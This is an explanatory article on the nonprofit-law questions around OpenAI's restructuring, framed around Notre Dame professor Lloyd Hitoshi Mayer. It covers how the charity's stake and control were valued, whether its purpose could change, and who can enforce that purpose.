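# Lloyd Hitoshi Mayer on what OpenAI owes its charitable purpose

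## Mayer and the plan to end the nonprofit's control of OpenAI

Lloyd Hitoshi Mayer is a professor at Notre Dame Law School in Indiana who studies how American law regulates nonprofit organizations. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity, with a legal duty to use everything it owned for a stated public purpose. In 2019 the charity set up a for-profit subsidiary that it controlled, to raise money from investors. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end that control. People in Mayer's field have dealt before, though never at this size, with the problem the plan raised, which is what people owe a charity when it turns out to own something enormously valuable and they want to take that asset over.

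### Mayer's work on charities

After Stanford and Yale Law School, Mayer clerked for a federal judge in Pennsylvania, then joined the Washington firm Caplin & Drysdale, where he worked mainly on tax questions for nonprofits. He moved to Notre Dame in 2005 and became a full professor in 2011, according to his Notre Dame Law School faculty page. He is also an elected member of the American Law Institute, whose Restatements summarize American law for judges and lawyers.

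Much of Mayer's writing concerns churches, lobbying and elections, but a steady part of it is about who oversees charities and how well they do it. He published an article in 2016 on whether the country's fragmented oversight of nonprofits works, and a handbook chapter in 2019 on the duties of people who run charities. He also published two pieces, in 2014 and 2018, on how to tax social enterprises, which are businesses that mix profit with a social aim. Those pieces are about as close as his publication list comes to a hybrid like OpenAI. Mayer was among the contributing editors of the Nonprofit Law Prof Blog when TaxProf Blog (2007) announced it, and he was still listed as an editor in 2015.

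No article, interview or blog post in which Mayer discusses OpenAI is easy to find. Journalists often quote him, but the long list of quotations in the University of Notre Dame's *Lloyd Hitoshi Mayer* included none about the company as of September 2026. He may still have written about it on the blog, so this is not evidence that he had no opinion. Other scholars and state officials have made the legal arguments about OpenAI. Mayer's published work is indirectly relevant to them, mainly on the question of who may enforce a charity's duties.

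His remarks on other charities give some idea of how he approaches a case. When asked about a nonprofit that paid for conservative influencers' security, he replied, "Why is this a charitable activity?" He said the influencers might well need protection but should pay for it themselves. His answer doesn't show how he would judge OpenAI, but other nonprofit lawyers asked OpenAI the same kind of question.

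### How a charity came to control an AI company

OpenAI's founders set it up in Delaware as a non-stock corporation, which issues no shares. As the economist Luigi Zingales explained in Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose?*, it relied on large donations, had no owners, and answered to a board that had to ensure its assets and work served the public. The founders wanted to do research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return."

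The legal wording of the purpose changed. Beaty (2024), in *OpenAI may have exceeded the limits of its split corporate structure*, reported that OpenAI's incorporation papers described a charity that would fund "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence." By April 2025, when legal scholars, nonprofit leaders and former employees published the open letter Not for Private Gain (2025), the articles of incorporation gave the purpose as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. By AGI, OpenAI means a system that can work largely on its own and do most paid work better than people can. The purpose in a charity's founding documents legally binds its board. A charity that has to make sure AGI benefits everyone therefore has a much better reason to want control of a company building it than a charity that can fulfill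 its purpose just by funding research.

By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that reaching AGI would require ever larger language models, which would cost billions of dollars. According to Understanding AI's *There may only be two people who can stop OpenAI's for-profit pivot*, the nonprofit therefore created a for-profit subsidiary, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. The terms had to give investors some prospect of a return while keeping the pursuit of that return from overriding the nonprofit's charitable purpose.

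The best known of those terms was the cap on profits. The earliest investors could make at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. The subsidiary's operating agreement, which Not for Private Gain quoted in a follow-up letter, put OpenAI's mission ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit." OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation." Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide what counted as AGI.

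The result was a stack of legal entities. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* places the nonprofit's board at the top and, at the bottom, a limited liability company that held the assets, including the intellectual property in the models. Investors and employees had rights to a capped share of the profits rather than ordinary shares. The nonprofit had the power to direct the whole business and a claim on any profits above the caps. That power and that claim were charitable assets, just as cash in its bank account would have been.

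The board used its power in November 2023, when it fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, threatened to move most of the staff to Microsoft. The directors gave way, and Altman returned under a new board. Investors had seen that directors who owed them no duty could upend the company over a weekend, and they began to write protections into their contracts. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in the fall of 2024 on the reported condition that the money would turn into debt if the company did not change its structure within two years. SoftBank, which pledged $30 billion the following spring, could hold back $10 billion if OpenAI did not convert by the end of 2025.

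OpenAI published its plan between those two deals, in December 2024. The subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares, and investors' returns would no longer be capped. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit, in this case OpenAI's mission. The PBC would run the business, and the nonprofit would give up control in return for a large sum to spend on charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI argued that it needed far more capital to stay at the front of the field, and that investors would supply it only on conventional terms. It also promised that the nonprofit would be the best equipped in the world.

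Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz, who study nonprofit law at UCLA, objected in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025) that the plan "turns the existing structure on its head." The same mission would have appeared in the governing documents of both the old subsidiary and the new PBC. But the old agreement ranked the mission above profit, while directors of an ordinary PBC weigh the two against each other. The charity would also have lost its power to dismiss the people making those decisions and become a separate grant-maker.

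### Why investors could not simply take over the assets

When the owners of an ordinary company sell it, they keep the money, but a charity has no owners. Its directors control the assets but may not treat them as their own. Its donors no longer own what they gave, as Dana Brakman Reiser of Brooklyn Law School has pointed out. The public is supposed to benefit, but its members hold no shares they could sell.

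Beaty explains that under tax law, money or property donated to a tax-exempt organization has to stay within the charitable sector. If the organization wants to become a for-profit business, the business generally has to pay another charity fair market value, the price on which a willing and informed buyer and seller would agree when neither is under pressure to deal. Some experts told Beaty that the same would hold if the OpenAI nonprofit survived and merely transferred assets to its for-profit side. A conversion can turn a charity's assets, such as control rights, into cash or shares, but the value has to remain charitable. After Blue Cross of California moved assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s, for example, two foundations ended up with more than $3 billion in stock.

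OpenAI had also written the restriction into its founding documents. The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* describes a December 6, 2024 letter to OpenAI from Christopher Lamerdin, a California deputy attorney general. Lamerdin reminded the company that its articles made its assets "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose," and asked what those assets were worth and how OpenAI planned to transfer them.

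Without such a rule, a founder could collect donations and tax advantages through the risky early years, then switch to private ownership as soon as the work became profitable. Meta made roughly this argument to California's attorney general in December 2024. Meta competes with OpenAI and had its own reasons to want the plan stopped, but the worry is sound. Tax was probably not the main advantage for OpenAI. Chan Loui read the founders' emails that came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and concluded that the founders had chosen the nonprofit form largely to recruit. Some early employees turned down higher salaries elsewhere because they believed in the mission.

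### Price, purpose and the right to object

In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the people who control a charity have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets." A board can do one without the other. It might get an excellent price for something the charity's purpose required it to keep, or pursue the purpose faithfully but sell its assets for too little.

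Protecting the assets is largely a matter of price. Beaty writes that a regulator would have to find out which assets belonged to the nonprofit, whether they included patents, licenses and commercial products, and how much giving up control of the subsidiaries was worth. Bret Taylor, who chaired the nonprofit's board, promised in October 2024 that it would receive "full value for its current stake" in the business. But it is not obvious that a "stake" includes the power to direct the company, for which a buyer normally pays extra.

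Even if the price were fair, it would be unclear whether the charity could make the deal. One former employee told Obsolete's *Inside OpenAI's Controversial Plan to Abandon its Nonprofit Roots* that fair market value should not be considered at all. The employee compared OpenAI to a nonprofit that exists to make nuclear technology benefit humanity and holds a controlling interest in the Manhattan Project in 1943, and asked how much money it should sell for. Michael Dorff, who directs a business law institute at UCLA, agreed that he could see no sum that would let the nonprofit pursue its mission better than control did. Chan Loui called the plan a change of purpose, for which OpenAI would have to go to court. Courts allow such changes only in narrow circumstances.

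OpenAI answered that its mission had stayed the same and only the means had changed. As Chan Loui acknowledged, a grant-maker with tens of billions of dollars could do a lot of good. The critics' argument depends on control being worth more to the mission than money. A harder problem for them is that the board lost the one time it used its control against the chief executive, in November 2023. Perhaps a better prepared board would have won. But if no board can use that control in practice, it is worth less to the charity than the Manhattan Project comparison implies.

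Horwitz told Beaty that the job of keeping OpenAI's promise to the public falls first to the board, and then to regulators and courts. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, said that regulators tend to look at how a board reached its decision, and often defer to it unless its members stand to gain. That exception was a problem for OpenAI's board, because at least seven of its ten directors, by Obsolete's count, had significant investments, either personally or through a spouse, in companies that did business with OpenAI. Ellen Aprill of UCLA, who has written two articles with Mayer on other subjects, told Axios in *OpenAI governance opens it to state AG pressure* (2025) that good rules and structures still depend on "the board doing its duty," and that money is very enticing.

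A charity has no shareholders to sue the board if it fails in its duties, so the state attorney general enforces those duties on the public's behalf. For OpenAI, this meant Kathy Jennings in Delaware, where the charity is incorporated, and Rob Bonta in California, where it operates. Donors such as Musk have a much weaker position, because a court will usually hear them only if the charity made a binding promise about how it would use their gift.

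Mayer had already written about this part of the dispute. In *Allocating State Authority Over Charitable Nonprofit Organizations* (2023), he examined how states divide the power to enforce charities' duties among attorneys general, judges, legislators and private parties. Critics of the system mostly complain that attorneys general are politicians, or that they enforce too little. Mayer found fundamental flaws in the proposals for reform and supported smaller changes. He would require attorneys general to get a state court's approval for every settlement they negotiate with a charity. He would let a charity's current directors, and in some cases a large enough group of its members, sue on its behalf. He would also let substantial donors, but not their heirs, enforce the explicit written terms of substantial gifts.

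Mayer wrote this more than a year before OpenAI announced its plan, so we can only infer how it applies. A donor who gave as much as Musk would clearly count as substantial, but would still need explicit written terms. The judge in Musk's case called it debatable whether his emails with Altman amounted to a contract. The proposal about settlements may matter more. If it covers agreements that the two sides reach before anyone sues, a judge would have had to approve the terms on which Bonta and Jennings eventually let OpenAI restructure.

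### From the December plan to the recapitalization

OpenAI never carried out the plan in its original form. On May 5, 2025, after discussions with both attorneys general, it announced that the nonprofit would keep control. O'Brien and Beaty (2025) reported the reversal the same day in *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*. The subsidiary would still become a PBC. OpenAI completed this recapitalization on October 28, 2025, and Altman described the new structure as "nonprofit in control, public benefit corporation sits under it" (MLex, *Altman lays out new OpenAI corporate structure following regulatory approval*, 2025). Bonta and Jennings signed agreements with the company. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept its power over the business, at least formally, and took ordinary shares in place of its claim on profits above the caps.

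## What the nonprofit should be paid for its stake and its control

Whether those shares were a fair exchange depends on what the charity gave up for them. Mayer is not known to have commented on the price. The fullest public arguments about it came from Horwitz, Chan Loui and Aprill, and from lawyers and investors who deal with company valuations professionally. Most of them accepted fair market value as the standard, but they disagreed about what it covered and how much it came to.

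### Why the price had to be fair market value

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Case Shows Complexity of Navigating Nonprofit Conversions* (2024) explains that a charity may merge with another charity or shrink, but can never become something other than a charity. What people call a conversion is a sale. If a charity sells a $10 billion asset for $4 billion, the public has lost $6 billion, even though nobody has taken money from the charity's bank account.

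Closing the charity would not have freed its assets for private use either. In *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024) point out that federal tax law makes a Delaware charity state in its certificate of incorporation where its property will go if it dissolves. Whatever remains after the charity has paid its debts must go to another charity or to a government, for public purposes.

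Federal tax law also limits who may profit from a charity. The ban on private inurement stops insiders, such as directors, officers and founders, from taking any of the charity's earnings. The ban on private benefit also covers outsiders, including investors, and allows them only incidental gains. Selling the nonprofit's stake or control too cheaply could break both rules. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) could then revoke the charity's tax exemption, or tax an insider on the excess benefit at rates that start at 25%. *Musk-OpenAI Trial Puts Nonprofit Law in Spotlight* (2026), from the University of Maryland's Smith School, quotes Samuel Handwerger, who teaches at the university, calling these "old, sleepy rules."

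Courts usually defer to boards, so anyone who challenges a sale normally has to show that the board went wrong. In Delaware, however, if most of a board has a conflict, the directors generally have to prove that the bargaining and the price were fair. The IRS takes a similar approach to sales to insiders. If board members without conflicts approve the price, rely on comparable sales and write down their reasons, the IRS has to show that the price was wrong, but they lose that protection if they skip those steps.

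Most of OpenAI's directors held investments in its business partners, but these did not make them part owners of the buyer, and a court might have treated some of the directors as independent. Still, fair market value is supposed to result from real bargaining, and it was unclear who would bargain for the charity. Transformer suggested that, ideally, valuation lawyers for the charity would have argued with lawyers for the company and its investors until they agreed. Chan Loui thought this unlikely, because the directors who had tried to protect the nonprofit's purpose had left and she understood the remaining board to be friendly to Altman. That left state officials largely responsible for checking the price, and Aprill and her colleagues had already warned that regulators' budgets were depleted.

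OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general in May 2025 that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations." Outsiders could not check whether this was true without knowing what the nonprofit owned.

### What the nonprofit had to sell

The nonprofit had a share of the subsidiary's profits, the right to everything above the investors' caps, an interest in OpenAI's technology, and control.

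Even the nonprofit's share of profits was unclear. The nonprofit owned the company that acted as general partner in the for-profit business, but Aprill and her colleagues wrote that they did not know how large that company's stake was. Chan Loui inferred that the nonprofit was probably entitled to no more than half of future profits, because OpenAI had reported no "controlled entities", as the tax code defines them, in a tax filing. Valuation experts could not tell Transformer whether OpenAI owed the charity closer to $1 billion or $100 billion.

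The right to profits above the caps is even harder to value. The nonprofit receives nothing from it until investors and employees have reached their caps, and everything after that. Suppose, with invented figures, that all the caps add up to $1 trillion and the nonprofit has no other claim. If OpenAI pays out $800 billion over its lifetime, the nonprofit gets nothing, but if it pays out $5 trillion, the nonprofit gets $4 trillion. The value of the right therefore depends on how likely such a large payout is, which no market data can settle. Someone who gives the $5 trillion outcome a 2% chance would value the right at $80 billion, before any discount for the wait, while someone who gives it a 10% chance would value it at $400 billion.

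This also limits what we can learn from the tax filing. A charity might be entitled to less than half the profits in an ordinary year but to most of them if the company later became hugely successful.

The main problem in valuing the technology is double counting, because any valuation of the for-profit business already included the models it owned. The nonprofit's board also had the power to decide what counted as AGI, which Microsoft's license did not cover. That power could have been worth an enormous amount or nothing, depending on whether and when AGI arrived.

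The buyer of a company listed on the stock market usually has to offer more than the market price of the shares, because a majority owner can replace the managers and change the strategy. The extra is called the control premium. Horwitz, Aprill and Chan Loui, writing for The Conversation in November 2024, put the value of control at 20% to 40% of the company's value.

OpenAI fits this model poorly. An ordinary buyer pays for control to make more money, but the nonprofit had control so that it could make less if necessary. Investors mostly wanted that control removed. Michael Labriola, a lawyer at Wilson Sonsini, told Transformer that removing it would make OpenAI significantly more valuable to them. The terms of the $6.6 billion funding round are also evidence of this, since OpenAI would have had to repay the money with 9% interest if it kept its structure. Somebody could at least estimate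 what investors would pay to remove the charity's control, but not what that control was worth to the mission. Chan Loui told 80,000 Hours how hard it is to put a figure on control.

The experts disagreed even about whether control needed a separate price. Karen Blackistone, general counsel at the investment firm Hangar Management, said the law did not require a buyer to pay for it separately from the nonprofit's share of the company. Chan Loui and Horwitz thought the charity had to be compensated for everything of value it lost, including control. They seem to have the better argument, because the power to direct the business was a charitable asset. Blackistone's point would still hold if the negotiators made the nonprofit's share large enough to cover both its stake and its control.

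Criticism of OpenAI suggests a more awkward objection, which is that control the board would never use should be cheap. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told the two attorneys general that the nonprofit had been "little more than a rubber stamp" since at least November 2023, and wanted it dissolved and its assets put to charitable use. Even if that board would never have used its control, a later one might have, and investors would presumably have paid a good deal to know that no board ever could.

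### Three estimates

Three simple calculations show how far apart reasonable methods can be.

| Method | Calculation | Result | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest likely profit share, October 2024 | 50% of $157 billion | $78.5 billion | The nonprofit held as much as its tax filing allowed, and control added nothing |
| Reported offer, February 2025 | 25% of $260 billion | $65 billion | Press reports had the share right, and OpenAI set it fairly |
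| Control alone, early 2025 | 20–40% of $300 billion | $60–120 billion | Control of OpenAI is comparable to control of an ordinary company |

The profit-share figure is an upper limit on the value of one asset. It leaves out the value of control and may also undervalue the right to profits above the caps. The $157 billion valuation probably included some of the benefit of taking rights away from the charity, since investors expected the structure to change.

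Under a plan reported in the press, the nonprofit would have received a quarter of the business. The $65 billion is that share of $260 billion, which LifeSync Media, a newsletter, gave as the expected value of the business in OpenAI's next funding round, so it is not really a valuation. The same share had been worth about $37.5 billion in the fall of 2024. It rose because investors raised their estimate of the company, not because the charity negotiated a better deal.

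The control figure is the roughest of the three. It applies a percentage taken from other companies, where control means something different, to a valuation that was changing quickly. At the October 2024 valuation of $157 billion, the same percentages give only $31 billion to $63 billion. We also can't simply add the control figure to the profit share, because half of $157 billion plus a premium of 20% to 40% comes to between $110 billion and $141 billion. That would have left Microsoft, every other investor and the staff with at most $47 billion, which they would never have agreed to. So either the nonprofit's profit share was well below half, or the two figures partly measure the same thing.

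### Musk's offer as a floor

On February 10, 2025, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion. It was not completely clear what they wanted to buy, but Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI* assumed the bid covered everything the nonprofit owned, including its control of the business and its claim on profits above the caps. Altman turned it down on social media almost immediately, and OpenAI formally rejected it within days.

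Musk's $97.4 billion bid mattered because it was about $32 billion more than a quarter of a $260 billion company, which would be $65 billion. Robert Bartlett of Stanford Law School said the board was "on perfectly solid footing" in refusing the bid, but could not ignore its ramifications. Fortune (2025) reported that Musk might have raised the minimum OpenAI had to give the nonprofit. If an outsider will pay $97.4 billion for assets, a board that lets its own subsidiary have them for $65 billion needs a very good explanation.

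OpenAI could give a reason to discount Musk's offer. He owned a competitor, xAI, and was suing the company. The investor Steve Jang told Fortune (2025) that Musk was making a strategic move and probably never expected the board to accept. A bidder who expects to be refused risks little by making an offer. Fair market value also assumes a buyer who wants the asset at that price, but a rival may pay more than it is worth to anyone else because he also gains if a competitor has to change its plans.

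OpenAI could also have said that control was not for sale, which would have been a complete answer if the nonprofit had meant to keep control. But in February 2025 OpenAI was still planning to end that control, so the nonprofit was selling it, though not to Musk. It seems fairest to treat the bid as evidence that the board had to examine, not as a minimum price. A serious valuation could have come out below $97.4 billion, but it would have had to include the reasons.

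### What the foundation received

OpenAI never had to set a full price for the nonprofit's stake and control, because it dropped the plan to end that control. In the recapitalization of October 2025, the foundation received about 26% of the public benefit corporation. According to a news report reproduced by the Longterm Wiki, that stake was worth $130 billion and Microsoft's 27% stake was worth $135 billion. Both figures imply a company worth about $500 billion. The foundation also received a warrant, a right to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after fifteen years.

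The foundation's $130 billion stake is above every estimate in the table, but at 26% of the company it is barely more than the 25% that the press had reported a year earlier. The improvement is somewhat larger than one percentage point, because new investors had bought in since then and would normally have diluted a 25% stake. Because the foundation formally kept control, nobody had to pay it a control premium. The remaining question is whether 26% and a warrant were enough for the profit rights it gave up.

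Delaware's attorney general had the investment bank Moelis review the terms. Under the court-approval rule Mayer recommends, a judge could have asked to see how the bank reached its view.

Critics charge that the nonprofit gave up tens or hundreds of billions of dollars to which it was already entitled. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, thought it obvious that "the majority of future profit interests" had belonged to the nonprofit before the deal. The reply, based on OpenAI's case for restructuring, is that a company that cannot raise money on ordinary terms may never earn enough to reach the caps on investors' returns. Ordinary shares in a well-funded company gain value as it grows, and they are easier to sell or borrow against.

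The two sides disagree about how likely a very large payout is. In the earlier invented example, the caps total $1 trillion and OpenAI will pay out either $800 billion or $5 trillion. If the larger outcome has a 2% chance, the old right is worth $80 billion and a 26% stake is worth about $230 billion, so the nonprofit did very well. If the chance is 10%, the old right is worth $400 billion and the stake about $317 billion. The nonprofit then gains from the exchange only if the new funding raises the chance of the larger outcome from 10% to about 18%. The warrant would narrow the gap by an amount that depends on its terms. People who take OpenAI's predictions about AGI most seriously therefore have the most reason to worry about the price.

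California had dealt with a smaller version of this problem in the Blue Cross case. After selling part of its for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, to investors, Blue Cross argued that it owed the public nothing for a conversion because it was still a nonprofit. Regulators disagreed, and the stock eventually went to two foundations independent of the company. The San Francisco Foundation and its fellow petitioners asked California's attorney general to follow the example of those years, with a full valuation of OpenAI's charitable assets and their transfer to independent nonprofits.

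The attorneys general instead accepted a foundation whose board largely overlaps with the company's. "They're tied together, not just at the hips but at the ankles," Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Independence matters to the price as well as to governance, because an independent foundation would have had strong reason to push for a larger share. It could also have sold its stock whenever that suited its charitable work.

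The stake has since grown. On December 31, 2025, the foundation held about $167 billion, made up of about $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Those values were almost a year old when they became public. The New York Times reported on the holdings on December 1, 2026, in an article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The foundation made about $41 million in grants in 2025, roughly 0.02% of its year-end holdings, though it had owned the shares for only two months.

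Whether the nonprofit got a fair price depends on what both sides could reasonably have known in October 2025 and on what the charity gave up. Horwitz and her colleagues drew attention to the gains that investors made after health-care charities converted. Those gains do not prove that the charities sold too cheaply, since some of the gains may have come from good management or luck. For the same reason, a rise in the value of the nonprofit's stake would not prove that it got a good deal. OpenAI's growth may even strengthen the critics' argument. The more valuable the company becomes, the more likely it is that its profits would have passed the caps, and under the old terms the nonprofit would have received everything beyond them.

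## Whether the charitable purpose can change and who can enforce it

Even if OpenAI's nonprofit had received a fair price for control, that would not have settled whether it could give up control without changing its purpose. Mayer is not known to have commented on that question or on what regulators should have done. The most detailed arguments came from Chan Loui and Horwitz, from *Not for Private Gain*, and from OpenAI's lawyers.

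### The wording of the purpose

The certificate of incorporation that OpenAI filed on April 23, 2020, gives the purpose as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, "including by conducting and/or funding artificial intelligence research." Chan Loui also quotes a passage that allows the charity to support the technology's safe development and distribution, and another that promises the results "will benefit the public." Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) points out that the certificate also rules out "the private gain of any person."

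In tax filings, Beaty reported, OpenAI described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity." The mission on the OpenAI Foundation's website no longer includes the word "safely." OpenAI made its most demanding promises in its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles. It declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build beneficial AGI. It also promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it.

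Of these texts, only the certificate sets the nonprofit's legal purpose. Delaware courts follow a certificate's plain meaning and consider other evidence only if the wording is ambiguous, while California courts are somewhat readier to hear such evidence. The Charter and the tax filings could help a judge interpret the purpose, but they could not add to it. The Charter had more force inside the old for-profit subsidiary. The subsidiary's operating agreement, quoted in Not for Private Gain, ranked the Charter's principles above profit. The difference between these kinds of text also appears in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque 2026), which compares the missions of leading AI companies. Anthropic's promise to benefit humanity comes from its certificate of incorporation, but OpenAI's line about a fiduciary duty comes from the Charter.

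The passages that Chan Loui quotes from the certificate don't mention control of a company, so critics have to infer it from the word "ensure." A charity that only makes grants can hope AGI turns out well, but it is hard to see how it could ensure this with no say over anyone who builds AGI. But no charity can guarantee such an outcome, so a court might read "ensure" as an aim and leave the board to choose the means.

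### Amendment and cy pres

Changing the certificate is fairly easy. Under Delaware's General Corporation Law, a non-stock corporation can amend its certificate if a majority of all the directors approve and the corporation files the amendment with the state, unless the certificate requires more. OpenAI has evidently done this before, since its 2015 incorporation papers gave a looser purpose. The directors must still meet their duties to the charity, but they don't have to persuade a court that the new purpose is better.

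A charity that amends its purpose must still use the assets it already holds for the old one. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), some trustees of a college of osteopathy sued to stop the majority from turning it into a conventional medical school. The California Supreme Court said that "charitable contributions must be used only for the purposes for which they were received." OpenAI's board could perhaps have adopted a new purpose for future donations, but almost everything valuable the nonprofit had, including control of the subsidiary, was already committed to the old one.

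To redirect those assets, a charity normally needs a court to apply cy pres, the doctrine that allows a similar purpose to replace a failed one. The state attorney general takes part in the case. As Chan Loui and Horwitz explained in Bloomberg Law, the court first decides whether the existing purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. If it has, the court considers the proposed replacement, which must be as near as possible to the original.

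Ensuring that AGI benefits humanity is neither unlawful nor impossible. A purpose is wasteful when a charity has more money than the purpose needs, and OpenAI said it had too little. The remaining ground was impracticability, and there OpenAI had a real argument. In *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter sent to Bonta on May 15, 2025, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that many potential investors had declined to take part in recent funding rounds because of its structure. The Charter also says that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge to influence AGI's effects on society. If the nonprofit's control drove investors away, the company might fall too far behind for the nonprofit to have that influence.

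Chan Loui and Horwitz replied that the purpose was to protect humanity, not to win the race to AGI. The Charter supports them, since it allows OpenAI to fulfill its mission by helping others achieve it. OpenAI also later completed its recapitalization with the nonprofit still formally in control, which weakens the case for impracticability. Investors got uncapped shares and a weaker nonprofit in return, so this doesn't show that they would have accepted the old structure. But OpenAI seems never to have needed to end the nonprofit's control altogether.

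To avoid both procedures, OpenAI argued that it was changing only its activities. Chan Loui thought this plausible for a charity with a general purpose, but not for one whose main activity was to oversee the development of AGI. A California appeals court considered a similar argument in *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), where a charity had leased out its hospital and wanted to spend the rent on clinics for the poor. The court held that the charity had to keep running a hospital, and wrote that "the desirability of the new use" was not the issue.

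The comparison is imperfect because the hospital's articles committed it to running a hospital, whereas OpenAI's certificate lets it conduct AI research, fund it, or both. A foundation that spent its money on making AGI safe might fit that wording. But the December 2024 plan was to make grants in health care, education and science, which are hard to fit within the wording even if it is read generously.

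OpenAI could also have argued that its earliest donations were given for the looser purpose of 2015, which a grant-maker could satisfy. But that argument was difficult to make after April 2025, when OpenAI told the court in Musk's case that it had had "one mission" since its founding, to ensure that AGI benefits all humanity.

### Whether money could replace control

The signers of the open letter cited a 2002 Pennsylvania case to support their view that no price would be high enough. A charitable trust wanted to sell its controlling interest in Hershey Foods, the chocolate maker, and the state's attorney general sued to stop it. The court found that even a control premium would be inadequate, since hardly any other trust controlled a company of that kind. The decision doesn't bind courts in Delaware or California, but it shows that judges can treat control as something a charity can't simply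 buy back later.

Chan Loui and Horwitz did not go quite so far. They accepted that the nonprofit need not remain the parent company if it received fair market value, if more than half of its directors had no economic interest in OpenAI or its partners, and if its new work included monitoring and reporting on AI companies, including OpenAI.

This seems easier to defend than the claim that no arrangement could work, especially since the old board had failed when it tried to use its control. It would still have been a large loss, because a board in control can stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, while a monitor can only warn the public that the release is coming.

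By the time OpenAI's lawyers wrote to Bonta, the company had announced that the nonprofit would keep control. In a statement quoted by Lawfare, it said it made the decision after "hearing from civic leaders" and "constructive dialogue" with the two attorneys general. The attorneys general probably mattered more because, unlike the civic leaders, they could take OpenAI to court. Altman conceded that it would "maybe be easier" to raise money as a "fully normal company," Fortune (2025) reported.

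In the letter, the lawyers said that the mission would continue and that nothing resembling a sale or conversion would take place. The nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them at any time. It would also have to consent to any sale of the company or change to its mission. The lawyers rejected the comparison with the health-care conversions of the 1990s, which they said rested on statutes that didn't apply to OpenAI. They said Mozilla was a better comparison because a nonprofit foundation controls the company that makes the Firefox browser.

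Chan Loui and Horwitz were criticizing a plan under which the nonprofit would have lost control, so none of this refutes them. Once OpenAI promised that the nonprofit would keep control, it no longer had to show that money could replace that control. The argument then turned to how much control the nonprofit would really have over a company whose directors no longer had to put the mission first.

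### Who can enforce the purpose

Delaware's attorney general, Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity," according to Delaware News (2025), the state's official news service. She opened her review on October 9, 2024, more than two months before OpenAI published its plan. Public Citizen pointed out that California's attorney general, Bonta, could even ask a court to dissolve a nonprofit that failed to carry out its purposes. It was never settled which state's law would govern a dispute between the attorneys general and OpenAI, because OpenAI's lawyers chose not to argue the point while talks were going well.

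The IRS can impose tax penalties, but it can't order a board to keep control of a company. It also tolerates a good deal of change in a charity's plans. Steinberg, the nonprofit lawyer, told Beaty that OpenAI could change its plans without a problem as long as it reported the changes in its annual returns, which it had done.

Donors are in the weakest position to enforce the charitable purpose, as Musk's lawsuits show. After he first sued in 2024, an article in ProMarket predicted that his claims under California law would fail. He later asked California to make him a relator, a private person whom the attorney general allows to sue on the state's behalf, but the state refused.

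In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who was hearing Musk's federal case, declined to block the restructuring before trial but offered an early trial. In an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Emergency pod*, Chan Loui suggested that the judge could also appoint a "special interest party" to protect the public if she thought an attorney general was staying out of the case for political reasons. Both attorneys general eventually acted.

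The case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. On May 18 the jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue. According to Gadinis (2026), a law professor at Berkeley, the judge said she would have dismissed the case herself. Northwestern University (2026) also reported that the case failed because it came too late. The outcome therefore doesn't settle whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust, which would have legally bound the money to a particular use, or whether OpenAI broke one. Gadinis raised the possibility of an appeal, but there is no sign yet that a higher court has ruled.

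Time limits on lawsuits are awkward here because OpenAI changed gradually. *OpenAI's evolution examined amid Musk lawsuit* (University of Auckland, 2026) describes a "mission drift" in which OpenAI adopted safeguards at each stage and then came under pressure from funders and business partners. A donor who sues at the first sign of drift may have little evidence, but one who waits for clear evidence may miss the deadline. Mayer's proposal to let substantial donors enforce the written terms of their gifts would not solve this problem unless it also changed the time limits. Attorneys general have more time. California law gives its attorney general ten years to sue over the misuse of charitable assets.

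### The conditions of October 2025

Bonta and Jennings agreed not to object to the recapitalization in return for 20 concessions, and they did not sue. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compared the concessions with the earlier structure.

| | 2019 to October 2025 | Since October 28, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission ahead of profit | In all decisions | In safety and security decisions |
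| Nonprofit's power over the business | Control of management | Power to appoint and remove PBC directors, and to halt the release of a model |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No separate right |
| The Charter | Ahead of profit, by contract | Adopted as the PBC's principles, but not in its certificate |
| Attorneys general | General authority over the nonprofit | Authority over the nonprofit's narrower role, plus specific conditions and regular meetings |

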